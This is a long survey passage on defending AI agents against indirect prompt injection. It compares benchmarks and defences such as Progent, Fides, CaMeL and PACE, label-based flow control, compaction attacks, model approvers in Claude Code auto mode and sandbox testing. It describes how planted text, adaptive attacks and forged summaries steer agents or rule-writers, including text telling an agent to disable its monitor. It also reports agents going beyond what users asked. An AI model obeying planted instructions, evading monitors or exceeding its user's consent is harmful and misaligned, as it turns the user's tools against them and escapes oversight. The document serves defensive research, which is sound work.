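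Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require such a change, covering shopping, GitHub and daily life, with 560 attack cases. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. Each also includes an outside instruction that the agent should follow, such as a shop's request to log in before paying, so a defence that ignores all outside instructions will fail.

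The table gives results for GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model. Tool Filter removes tools that the request does not seem to need. Progent has a model write rules about which tools the agent may use and update those rules during the task. DRIFT makes a plan first and has a model judge any departure from it.

| Defence | Tasks solved without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
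| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 9.0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL also solved no tasks with the three other models in the main comparison. Its perfect security score therefore means little, because an agent that was switched off would score the same. Meta SecAlign has the best balance of security and usefulness in the table, but AgentDyn uses a fixed attack text, and Meta SecAlign did badly against the adaptive attacks described earlier. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the newest models and present AgentDyn mainly as a test of usefulness.

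Li and colleagues chose only tasks that fixed plans handle badly, so CaMeL's score of zero doesn't estimate how it would perform in ordinary work. They also told agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so the results don't cover designs in which a person decides how to handle unexpected steps.

Missing policies may also partly explain a score of exactly zero across a mixed set of requests. *AutoDojo* (2026), which reuses AgentDyn's tasks, leaves CaMeL out because CaMeL would need extensive policies for each group of tasks. *AutoDojo* counts 18 of the 60 requests as fully specified, 30 as leaving a detail open and 12 as leaving an action open. This count is compatible with Li and colleagues' claim that every task needs replanning, because even a fully specified purchase can involve an unplanned step, such as reading a one-time code from an email.

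### Letting the plan change

Xiang and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, argue that an agent must be able to revise both its plan and its policy during a task. In one of their examples, an agent has to fetch sales figures from a billing service, but the service has retired the address in the plan. A fixed plan would keep failing. Under their proposal, the agent finds the new address in the documentation and suggests a revised plan. A second model judges the revision using only a structured record of the plan and the proposed change, without access to the page that prompted it. A separate enforcer then checks each action against the policy.

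They also suggest having a model write a small checking program for each result. If the agent has to extract a company's quarterly revenue from a web page, the program might accept only digits from one cell of a particular table. A planted paragraph elsewhere on the page would then have no effect on the answer.

Xiang and colleagues accept that relying on a model's judgement rules out a formal guarantee. They aim to make crude attacks fail and successful ones require substantial resources. They report no experiments. In their billing example, the new address comes from outside text, so the second model may be unable to tell a genuine replacement from an attacker's. Recording the address's source would help only if outsiders could not edit that source.

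Wen and colleagues' AgentSys lets the main agent see results and change its plan, but restricts what it sees. Before each tool call, the main agent declares which fields it expects, such as a list of names and email addresses. A temporary worker, a separate model call with its own context, extracts those fields from the raw result. The main agent receives only the worker's structured answer, and the software discards the worker's context.

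A worker can make further tool calls. If a call could change something, a validator model compares it with the user's request and the list of earlier calls, without seeing any raw results. If the validator rejects the call, another model deletes from the result any text that looks like instructions, and the worker tries again.

Discarding raw text matters because planted instructions otherwise stay in the context and can take effect at any later step. When Wen and colleagues tested an unprotected agent on tasks with four tool calls, attacks that arrived with the first result succeeded 60.5% of the time, compared with 5.9% for those that arrived with the third.

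On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, AgentSys reduced attack success from 30.7% to 0.78%. It solved 64.4% of tasks without attacks, slightly more than the unprotected agent, perhaps because the main agent's context stayed short. Without the validator and the text remover, the isolated workers held attack success to 2.19%, but the share of tasks solved fell to 56.1%. An automated attacker that revised its text after each failure raised attack success against the full system to 2.06% overall and 6.9% in the banking tasks.

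AgentSys gains this flexibility by dropping the dual-model design's rule that untrusted text never reaches the planner. A field for a name can hold any text, including an instruction, and the main agent reads it. The main agent also accepts any well-formed JSON object, so no fixed rule rejects an extra field that a worker adds because of planted text. The validator reviews only the workers' calls, so it doesn't check the main agent's next call if text in a field steers that agent.

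Wen and colleagues tested AgentSys on AgentDojo and on a second benchmark of single-step tasks. All four also worked on AgentDyn, but its published comparison does not include AgentSys, so it is unclear whether isolated workers could solve AgentDyn's tasks, none of which CaMeL solved.

### Dividing the triage agent's work

The hypothetical triage agent has two jobs, and they need different designs. Labelling issues suits map-reduce. For each issue, a model without tools returns one label from a fixed list and the number of an earlier issue that reports the same bug, if there is one. Ordinary code checks that the label and any earlier issue in the output exist, applies the label and posts a reply that the maintainers wrote in advance. A stranger can still get their own issue mislabelled, but no text from an issue or a web page can reach a public comment. This removes the two harms involving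 comments that remained after the owner restricted the token. The drawback is that the agent can no longer answer questions the maintainers did not foresee.

Planning is harder to separate from reading when an agent writes fixes, because it has to read the failing tests, change the code and read the new results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a quarantined model convert outside documentation and code into a strict list of functions, with names of no more than 30 characters. Planted instructions would be unlikely to survive the conversion, but the coding agent would also lose the explanations and examples that make documentation useful. The agent would still need the error log in some form, and untrusted code can influence what the log contains.

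For this job, the owner can instead use the disposable machine described earlier, which holds no token, and let the agent read freely there. Planted text can then affect the proposed fix but cannot publish it, so the repository's safety depends on the check the proposal must pass before anyone merges it.

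## Checking each action, by rule or by a person

Software can apply a rule to check each fix, email, payment or public comment an agent proposes, or a person can decide whether to approve it. Software applies a rule consistently however many requests it handles, but someone has to write the rule in advance. A person can judge cases that the rule's writer didn't foresee, but people stop paying attention when they are asked to approve one action after another.

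### A checkpoint before every action

Narisetty and colleagues trace rule-based agent defences back to the reference monitor, which J. P. Anderson described in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every attempt to use a resource against a policy before letting it proceed. It must run every time, be protected from tampering by outsiders, and be small enough for people to verify.

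An agent system's checks can miss some actions, be open to tampering, or be impossible to verify fully. In Claude Code's GitHub Action, the sandbox covered shell commands but not the file-reading tool. Claude Cowork's proxy runs inside the virtual machine it guards, so code that took over the machine might interfere with the proxy. And if a language model decides which actions go ahead, nobody can verify its answer to every possible input.

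The monitor is still needed even when a tool has been reviewed before installation. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an email add-on whose code always does the same thing, with a written description that tells the model how to compose the message. One version of the description specifies a harmless template, and another tells the model to include a password. A reviewer who examined only the code would reach the same verdict on both. Monitoring software can compare the email's actual text and recipient with the user's request just before it is sent, and can still stop it.

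### How labels combine

A monitor that sees only a call to send an email cannot tell whether the user or a stranger supplied the address. Labels provide that information by recording who could have written each piece of data and who may read it. Under Biba's integrity model, a program that has read low-trust data may not change anything of higher trust. Dorothy Denning's work from 1976 supplies a general way to combine labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply both ideas to agents. When a new piece of data $z$ draws on $x$ and $y$, its label follows from theirs:

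$$\text{readers}(z) = \text{readers}(x) \cap \text{readers}(y)$$

$$\text{writers}(z) = \text{writers}(x) \cup \text{writers}(y)$$

When data from two sources is combined, only people who may read both sources may read the result, and anyone who could have written either source could have influenced it. A simpler version replaces the list of writers with two levels, trusted and untrusted, and treats the result as untrusted if any part is untrusted. Since nobody can reliably trace which words in a model's context shaped its output, the output takes the combined label of the whole context.

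Software can then apply two rules before a tool call. The trust rule allows a consequential action only if everything that influenced it is trusted. The readership rule allows data to be sent out only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

Suppose the hypothetical triage agent can read a private file of the project's unfixed security flaws. No one but the three maintainers can read or edit the file. A stranger files an issue asking whether a certain crash is a known problem, and the agent drafts a public comment using both the issue and the file. Because the draft uses the issue, it is untrusted, and because it uses the file, only the maintainers may read it. The table compares this draft with three others.

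| What the comment draws on | Trust | Permitted readers | Trust rule | Readership rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public manual that only maintainers can edit | Trusted | Everyone | Passes | Passes |
| The private file | Trusted | Three maintainers | Passes | Fails |
| The stranger's issue | Untrusted | Everyone | Fails | Passes |
| The private file and the issue | Untrusted | Three maintainers | Fails | Fails |

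An owner who requires both rules allows only the comment based on the manual. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser policy for tools that send data out, one that allows a call if it passes either rule. That policy would block only the comment that draws on both the file and the issue. The agent could still publish the private file, but only if no untrusted text had influenced it, in which case a maintainer presumably wanted the file published.

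The looser policy prevents a stranger from stealing the file, but the agent can still post a comment that repeats a dangerous link from the stranger's issue. To block that comment, the owner must also enforce the trust rule, and then the agent can't answer any issue without help.

### Fides and the price of checking labels

Fides, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, labels each field of a tool result separately. Before every tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with the policy. If the call fails this check, the agent gets a message explaining the refusal and can try something else.

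If untrusted text entered the planner's context, the whole context would become untrusted and most later actions would fail. Fides therefore moves untrusted fields into variables, as the dual-model design does, and leaves trusted fields visible. The planner can open a variable if it needs to, but its context then becomes untrusted.

The planner can also send an isolated model a yes-or-no question about a variable, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. The answer carries only one bit, too little to hold an instruction, so a policy can let the planner act on it. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the meeting's details into another variable, which goes directly to the calendar tool. A stranger could still put a false meeting in the calendar, but could not use the email's text to give the planner new instructions.

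Costa and colleagues tested agents on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, excluding cases that the benchmark had misjudged or that did no real harm. In the remaining cases, 152 injections succeeded against an unprotected agent, 21 against Fides with its policy checks switched off, and none against Fides with them on. An ordinary agent with the same checks also allowed none. The checks therefore provide the security, and the variables mainly help the agent remain useful. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

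| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Fides did worse on travel because the policy already allowed most travel tools in an untrusted context, while GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks. Some banking tasks would still fail under Fides with any model, because they ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, and reading the file makes the context untrusted.

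In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent judged the transactions by their amounts, which were trusted, and never opened the untrusted subject lines. Its context stayed trusted, so Fides allowed the password change. A planner can sometimes finish a task by avoiding text it doesn't need, though it may also miss a warning in that text.

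### Progent and rules on arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules about tools and their arguments instead of labels. A rule might allow Slack messages only to the user "alice". Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it. The check sits between the agent and its tools, so a builder can add it to an existing agent. When Progent runs as a separate proxy, however, it cannot check tools built into the agent, so it does not meet the requirement to run every time.

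Nobody can write suitable rules in advance for every request, so Progent has a model write them from the user's request and the list of tools. Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The initial rules allow only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks the agent to post a summary of recent mail to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules that allow the agent to read mail and post to Slack. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox, and the model may propose a rule that allows this too.

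Progent handles this risk with a solver, a program that tests logical formulas. If $A(P)$ is the set of all calls that policy $P$ allows, a new policy $P'$ takes effect automatically only when

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

The solver checks this for every possible argument. Any update that would allow a new call needs approval from a person or from a setting the owner has chosen. A deceived model can therefore propose letting the agent forward the inbox, but it cannot grant that permission. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval.

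With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On another benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones.

In the test that produced the 1.0% figure, Shi and colleagues had the software approve every expansion to simulate a careless user. The solver's safeguard therefore blocked nothing, so the result mostly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. The initial rules, with no updates, reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

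*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write such policies by hand, and that hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to relax the rules. The solver addresses the second objection only if someone reviews the expansions. Progent also doesn't track where an argument came from. If a task requires paying an account that the agent has to look up, the rule may have to allow any account, including an attacker's.

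PACE, by Li, Wang and colleagues, freezes a call's arguments before checking them, so that nothing can change them between the check and the action. It then looks up where each value came from and compares the call's effects with what the user has permitted. It derives these permissions, which can include a budget and an expiry time, only from the user's authenticated request. Across eight benchmarks and three families of models, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. It lowered the share of tasks that agents completed by at most three percentage points.

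These results come from a more permissive version than the one the paper's security proof covers. This version can restore a call after blocking it, or repair a call without rechecking it. None of 30 adaptive attempts to cause an unauthorised action succeeded, but even if the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be almost 10% at 95% confidence.

### When everything becomes untrusted

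An agent that reads mail or web pages will usually have untrusted text in its context within a few steps. Under the trust rule, it needs help with every consequential action after that. Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, argue that researchers have measured this burden unfairly because they usually compare a protected agent that may never ask for help with an unprotected agent that may do anything. Real products often ask a person before consequential actions, so Kolluri's team counts how many such requests an agent needs.

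The agent Prudentia adds two things to Fides. The planner can see the labels and policies, so it can avoid opening untrusted text unnecessarily. It can also ask the user to *endorse* a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than Fides on AgentDojo, and completed up to 9% more tasks with no intervention.

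A single endorsement also gives an attacker more opportunity, because if the email contains an instruction the user overlooked, the agent can carry it out without asking again. Kolluri and colleagues counted requests only in runs without attacks and assumed the user would approve them. Their results therefore show how much work Prudentia saves the user, but not how often a user would endorse a malicious email.

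Another approach is to trust certain sources for certain values. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to read the user's request and decide which sources may supply each sensitive argument, such as the recipient of a payment. The model never reads untrusted text. Ordinary code then checks that the value appears in an accepted source. If the user asks the agent to follow Alice's email, an account number in a message from Alice's verified address can pass, but not one from a stranger using her name.

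On the AgentDyn benchmark, where CaMeL solved no tasks, ROPE with GPT-4o-mini completed 36.7% of tasks and held attack success to 0.3%. Progent completed 6.7% of tasks, and an unprotected agent completed 46.7%. ROPE works because the user often names the right source. It doesn't protect the agent if someone has taken over that source, such as Alice's account.

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) uses the structure of tool results in a similar way. A mail tool returns the sender's address in its own field, while an injected instruction usually arrives in free text such as the body. SPILLWAY's basic check lets the agent write to an address that the user gave or that a tool returned in an address field. It normally refuses an address that appears only in the body of an email. A local model may restore some refused calls, for instance when the user asked the agent to send a report to an address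 in the meeting notes. It cannot affect calls that the basic check allows.

SPILLWAY let no standard AgentDojo attack through in any of 12 combinations of model and setting. However, part of this success comes from a filter that deletes text in the format of AgentDojo's standard injection. Against a separate attacker trained by reinforcement learning, average attack success stayed below 1%. SPILLWAY added less than one model call per task, compared with 2.2 to 13.6 for Progent and two other defences on the smallest of the three models. It checks where an action goes but not everything the action sends. It also treats a stranger who emails the user as a legitimate sender, so the agent may reply to them.

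### Assigning the first labels

All these checks depend on someone classifying each source correctly at the start. Narisetty and colleagues found this step under-specified in every system they surveyed, and warned that the deployed form of Fides treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer. A forgotten label would then stop a legitimate action, which somebody would probably notice, instead of letting a harmful one through.

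Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a real owner doesn't have a list of future attacks. No injections succeeded in their tests, which shows that the checks work when the labels are right but gives little evidence of how often an owner would get them right.

Listing who can write to each channel is a starting point, but the user's own messages are harder to classify. In the exercise where an Anthropic employee ran a colleague's prompt, a system that trusts everything the user enters would have labelled the malicious instructions as trusted.

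### When a summary takes the user's place

Labels can also disappear during compaction. When an agent's context nears the model's limit, the software has a model summarise the earlier conversation and continues from the summary. By the combining rule, the summary should be untrusted if anything in the conversation was. But *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex inserted the summary as a user message in all 1,108 automatic compactions recorded. A defence that takes its rules from the user's latest message may therefore take them from the summary.

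Fei and colleagues demonstrate the problem using a banking agent protected by Progent. The user asks how much they spent in March, and the agent reads a transaction containing an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the question didn't call for one. Compaction then produces a summary that lists the blocked payment as unfinished work. Progent writes new rules from that summary, and the only payment they allow is the one to the attacker.

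Progent's own integrations write rules once per session, but the researchers had changed it to write new rules for each request. With this change, the agent completed 68% of later tasks, compared with only 12% when the rules were fixed at the first request. An owner who wants an agent to work through a long session therefore has good reason to make the same change.

Advanced models often flagged injected instructions in their summaries but rarely flagged false data. In one test, the user had stated which account should receive the rent, and a planted notice listed a different account but contained no instructions. When the user later asked the agent to pay the rent, rules based on the user's own words never allowed payment to the false account. Rules based on the summary allowed it in 91% of cases with one rule-writing model and 59% with another.

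A better summary can't fully solve this. Let $p_{\text{genuine}}$ be the chance that the rules allow payment to the account in a genuine record, and $p_{\text{forged}}$ the chance for a forged one. Fei and colleagues prove that, for any system that sees only text and not its authorship,

$$p_{\text{genuine}} - p_{\text{forged}} \leq \mathrm{TV}$$

TV is the total variation distance between the text such a system sees when a record is genuine and when it is forged. If a forgery follows the format and typical values of genuine records exactly, TV is zero, and the system must accept forged and genuine records equally often.

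The researchers' solution is to let the agent continue from the summary but give the rule-writer only the user's original messages. Software attaches a cryptographic tag to each message when it arrives, then checks after compaction that the messages are unaltered, complete and in order. If a check fails, the agent gets no permissions. In 40 attacked AgentDojo sessions, no attacker action succeeded. An attacker can still stop the agent from working by making the checks fail, and text the user pastes in still counts as the user's own.

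Repetition can weaken labels even without compaction. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes that an action or value introduced by untrusted text should stay labeled with that origin, however often the agent repeats it. Otherwise an attacker's account number could look legitimate just because it appears in several earlier tool calls.

### How well people review actions

Rules can't clear every action, so agent systems usually ask the user about the rest. The 93% approval rate mentioned earlier for Claude Code had risen to 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

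Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The model that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

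The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers might be more careful with their own projects. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, because the stakes stayed the same throughout. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default.

People seem to pay more attention when they are asked fewer questions, each about a larger decision. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must be about design rather than safety, but they show that users read plans closely enough to disagree.

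Removing permission prompts can be better than improving them, and Claude Code's sandbox removed 84% of them. Anthropic found that experienced users turn on automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. This kind of supervision depends on users noticing when the agent goes off course, which gets harder as its commands become more complex or several agents work at once.

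### Using a model as the approver

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated approver that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the approver that a dangerous command is fine, and leaving out the results keeps most injected text away from the approver. If the agent follows a file's instruction to send passwords to an outside address, the approver sees the attempt, which the user never requested, but not the instruction.

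A quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower one reconsiders whatever the first check flagged. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the two checks together wrongly blocked 0.4%. They caught about 83% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver had recognised the danger but took something the user had said as broader consent than it was. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the approver's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode for high-stakes infrastructure.

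The automated approver is not a full reference monitor, because nobody can verify a model's judgement in advance and some actions never go through the approver. Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside the project without consulting the approver, so it would miss a harmful change to a build script there. The approver works best alongside firm limits on what the agent can access.

In auto mode, after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands the decision to a person, or stops if nobody is there. Its approver should never allow certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

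### What an approval request must show

A useful approval request gives the person the facts they need to decide. If the agent writes the description, injected text could influence it, so ordinary software should build the request from the call it is about to run. The software should also show what the command will actually do, including the effects of any script it runs, because a harmless-looking command may run a script that the agent has just written.

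Labels can supply other useful facts, especially where the data came from and who will be able to read it. For the triage agent's comment about the crash, the request might look like this:

```
Post a public comment on issue 412?

Text:         "This is a known flaw. Until we fix it, turn off previews."
Who can read: everyone
Based on:     issue 412, from an outside account
              flaws.txt, private to three maintainers
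Reason:       the comment may reveal part of flaws.txt
Undo:         deleting it will not help people who have read it
```

A maintainer who is shown the comment can see at once that it would reveal a security flaw, but would miss the problem if asked only whether the agent may use its comment tool. Similarly, the user who wants to send Bob a document would have a reason to check Bob's address if told that it came from notes other people can edit.

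Some people can't judge a request however clearly it is written, which is why Claude Cowork relies on a virtual machine instead of asking office workers to approve shell commands. Even an expert can't confirm from the request alone that a department head approved a refund. In that case, the request should include where the reviewer can verify the approval, or go to someone who already knows about it.

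### Which actions still deserve a person

Human review is best reserved for actions that are hard to reverse, affect other people and go beyond what the user clearly asked for. Examples include changes to live systems, payments to new accounts and updates that would widen the agent's own permissions. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Users should also decide each time whether to publish private data, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on what is sent and who receives it. Kolluri and colleagues let users endorse untrusted data once, but deliberately offer no similar option for making private data public, so the user has to approve each call that would do so.

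The triage agent should need a maintainer's approval to post any comment that draws on the private file, and a maintainer should review each proposed fix before merging it. If the agent proposes so many fixes that the maintainers start approving them without reading them, the owner should limit how many it can submit per day.

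## Testing whether the design holds

The hypothetical triage agent is now designed to run in a disposable machine with a narrow token and a restricted network, and a maintainer reviews its fixes. A reviewer still has to check whether those limits work. The most useful test is to assume that an attacker has already persuaded the model, then check what the rest of the system still allows it to do.

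To run the test, the tester replaces the model with a short program that outputs tool calls of the tester's choosing. The surrounding software handles these calls exactly as it would handle the model's. If the design separates planning from reading, the tester replaces the model that reads, because only that model receives hostile text. If a model writes the access rules, the tester has it output the most permissive rules possible.

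A test with the real model can mislead because the model may refuse to carry out the attack, and the reviewer may then credit the boundary with stopping it. In *AutoDojo*, the standard attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases with no defence installed, so any defence tested against that attack on that model would have looked excellent.

### Harmless checks for each boundary

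The tester can check every boundary without doing damage, using fake secrets, marker files and accounts set up for the purpose. For the triage agent, the checks might be:

| Boundary | Harmless check | Result the owner wants |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Look for a decoy key stored beside the real ones, and list all environment variables | The code finds neither the decoy nor any real secret |
| Network | Contact a server that the tester owns and nobody has approved | The server receives nothing |
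| Approved services | Upload a dummy file to a second test account at an approved service | The second account stays empty |
| Files | Write a marker file outside the work folder | No marker appears |
| Token | Add a label in a second test repository | GitHub refuses |
| Review | Try to merge a harmless change without approval | GitHub refuses |

The tester should repeat each check with every tool that could perform it. In Claude Code's GitHub Action, the shell could not read the agent's key, but the file-reading tool could. The tester should also repeat the file check through a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location. Anthropic warns that if software approves a path before following such links, a link inside a permitted folder can lead outside it.

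Each test that checks whether an action is blocked needs a matching test that should succeed, such as contacting an approved server. Otherwise, a request that fails because of a typo in the test could be mistaken for one that the system blocked.

The tester should also check whether each attack took effect instead of relying on the defence's alerts. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, built a benchmark in which each successful attack leaves a marker file or a known network event. They used it to test their own defence, Argus, which monitors an agent's system calls and can block them. In one set of 15 attacks on an agent running GLM-5.2, the planted text contained instructions to shut Argus down. Argus detected only 9 of the attempts, but none of the 15 disabled it. An alert can also arrive after the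 harm is done, and the benchmark counts that as a successful attack.

The persuaded-model test usually ends with a list of things the system still permits, such as the triage agent proposing a sabotaged fix. The owner then has to decide whether each one is acceptable.

### SandboxEval

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) provides 51 Python tests for environments that run generated code. Nineteen look for information about the system, its folders and its files, including environment variables. Another 17 cover changes to files and permissions, eight try to communicate with the outside, and seven cover dangerous operations such as filling the disk or shutting the machine down.

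The researchers avoided doing anything destructive in case the environment was badly configured. They ran the information tests directly. For file changes, they only checked whether the code had permission to make them. For dangerous operations, they used a harmless stand-in. For example, instead of filling the disk, they checked whether code could write to arbitrary folders. They acknowledge that a stand-in indicates a risk but does not prove what the real operation would do.

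They ran the tests on Dyff, an open-source platform for evaluating AI systems. Dyff runs untrusted code in gVisor with nearly all network traffic blocked. The test code could not reach any outside service, and it could write in only two system directories, neither of which offered an easy route to the host. But it could read environment variables that contained keys and internal addresses, so the team reviewed whether the container needed them. On a researcher's laptop, the code was able to communicate in every communication test, and it could also restart or shut down the machine.

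The laptop run also serves as a control. SandboxEval records "denied" both when a test hits a permission error and when it fails to return the expected result, so a broken test could be mistaken for one the sandbox blocked. Since the communication tests worked on the laptop, their failure on Dyff is good evidence that Dyff blocked them.

Rabin and colleagues also asked three small Code Llama models to write the tests. On average, only 16% of the output was valid Python. Removing the explanations mixed into it raised that to 40%, and most of the valid tests still needed repairs before they would run. Newer models would do much better, but a person should still confirm that each test can pass and fail for the right reasons.

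SandboxEval tests the machine where code runs. It doesn't test whether a token works beyond its intended scope, so the owner of an agent with credentials has to add that test.

### Why a fixed list of attacks still misleads

Boundary checks suit limits that ordinary software enforces. Many defences outside the model also depend on rules that a model writes for each task. Researchers usually report results for these defences on a benchmark such as AgentDojo. Narisetty and colleagues warn that AgentDojo's attacks are older than the defences. Nasr and colleagues had already shown that such results meant little for filters and trained models once attackers adapted.

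Disguising an instruction can get it past a filter, but it does not help against a rule-based defence that forbids the action. The attacker has to reach the goal through actions the rules allow, or get the rules changed. AgentDojo's standard attack text does neither, so a low attack success rate shows only that the defence blocks blunt requests for forbidden actions.

*AutoDojo* tests ten defences against adaptive attacks. A language model revises the planted text up to six times for each target, based only on how often earlier versions succeeded. The table gives attack success for agents running GPT-4o-mini on three of AgentDojo's four settings.

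| Defence | Standard attack | Adaptive attack | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

PIGuard and DataFilter, which both screen incoming text, weakened the most under adaptive attacks. The defences that restrict actions weakened much less. Some adaptive scores are lower than the standard ones because *AutoDojo* required each reported attack to be new text. A real attacker could use whichever version worked best, so the higher of the two scores is the safer estimate.

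The average also depends on what users ask for. Against PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request specified everything and in 54.2% when the request was open-ended, telling the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contained. In one successful attack on a bill payment, the planted text looked like an ordinary invoice with the attacker's account number, so PIGuard had no suspicious instruction to remove. Only 24 of the 389 attack cases involved open-ended requests, so an owner whose users often write "do everything on my list" should expect attacks to succeed more often than the 28.0% average.

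### The re-test of Progent

In June 2026 Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds agent security tools, reported their own test of Progent. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both to run the agent and to write Progent's rules. They took the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings, paired each one with every attack goal, and ran the whole test three times.

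Their adaptive attack targeted the model that updates the rules. It presented the harmful action as a routine step that somebody had already authorised, to try to get the model to permit it. The table shows average attack success.

| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
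| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 38.7% to 6.4%, and under the adaptive attack the rate was 4.0%. These averages exclude the office setting, where no attack succeeded even without a defence. When Narisetty and colleagues checked a typical run there, they found that the agent had received the planted text but ignored it and answered the user's question.

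The adaptive attack may have done worse than the standard one because it was poorly designed. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite disguise also made the agent less likely to obey. In banking, where the adaptive attack did better, the percentages correspond to 8 successes in 216 attempts, compared with 4 for the standard attack. Their three runs gave similar results, but all three used the same tasks, so the similarity is little evidence of how Progent would do on others.

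The researchers list the main limits as a weak agent, a single hand-made attack template and no computer-optimised attack. They also did not test an attack that uses only actions Progent permits, which they call the next question. They conclude that the result fits the view that rule-based defences are harder to beat than filters, but does not establish it. *AutoDojo*'s results for Progent, obtained with stronger models and an automated attacker, also fit that view. But that attacker practised against a different rule-writing model from the one in the final test, so an attacker that practised on the real system might do better.

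With Progent's protection, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. In the office setting, completion fell from 56.3% to 28.5% even though there was no successful attack to prevent.

### Measuring safety and usefulness together

Attack success can fall because the agent does less, as it did with CaMeL on AgentDyn, and *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) counts even a safe refusal as zero attack success. A reviewer therefore needs five measurements from the same system:

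- the share of attacks that succeed
- the share of tasks completed without an attack
- the share of tasks completed under attack
- the cost in money, model calls and waiting time
- the number of approvals the agent requests

The invented figures below are for 100 tasks, each run once normally and once with an attack.

| Design | Successful attacks | Tasks done, no attack | Tasks done, under attack | Cost per task | Approvals requested |
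|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40 | 80 | 60 | 10 cents | 0 |
| Random stopping | 10 | 20 | 15 | 2.5 cents | 0 |
| Access rules | 10 | 72 | 68 | 14 cents | 5 |
| Access rules and frequent approvals | 4 | 78 | 75 | 14 cents | 120 |

The second design stops three tasks in four at random, before they start. This cuts successful attacks from 40 to 10 without detecting any of them. The design matches the access rules on successful attacks, but the two differ in how many tasks they complete.

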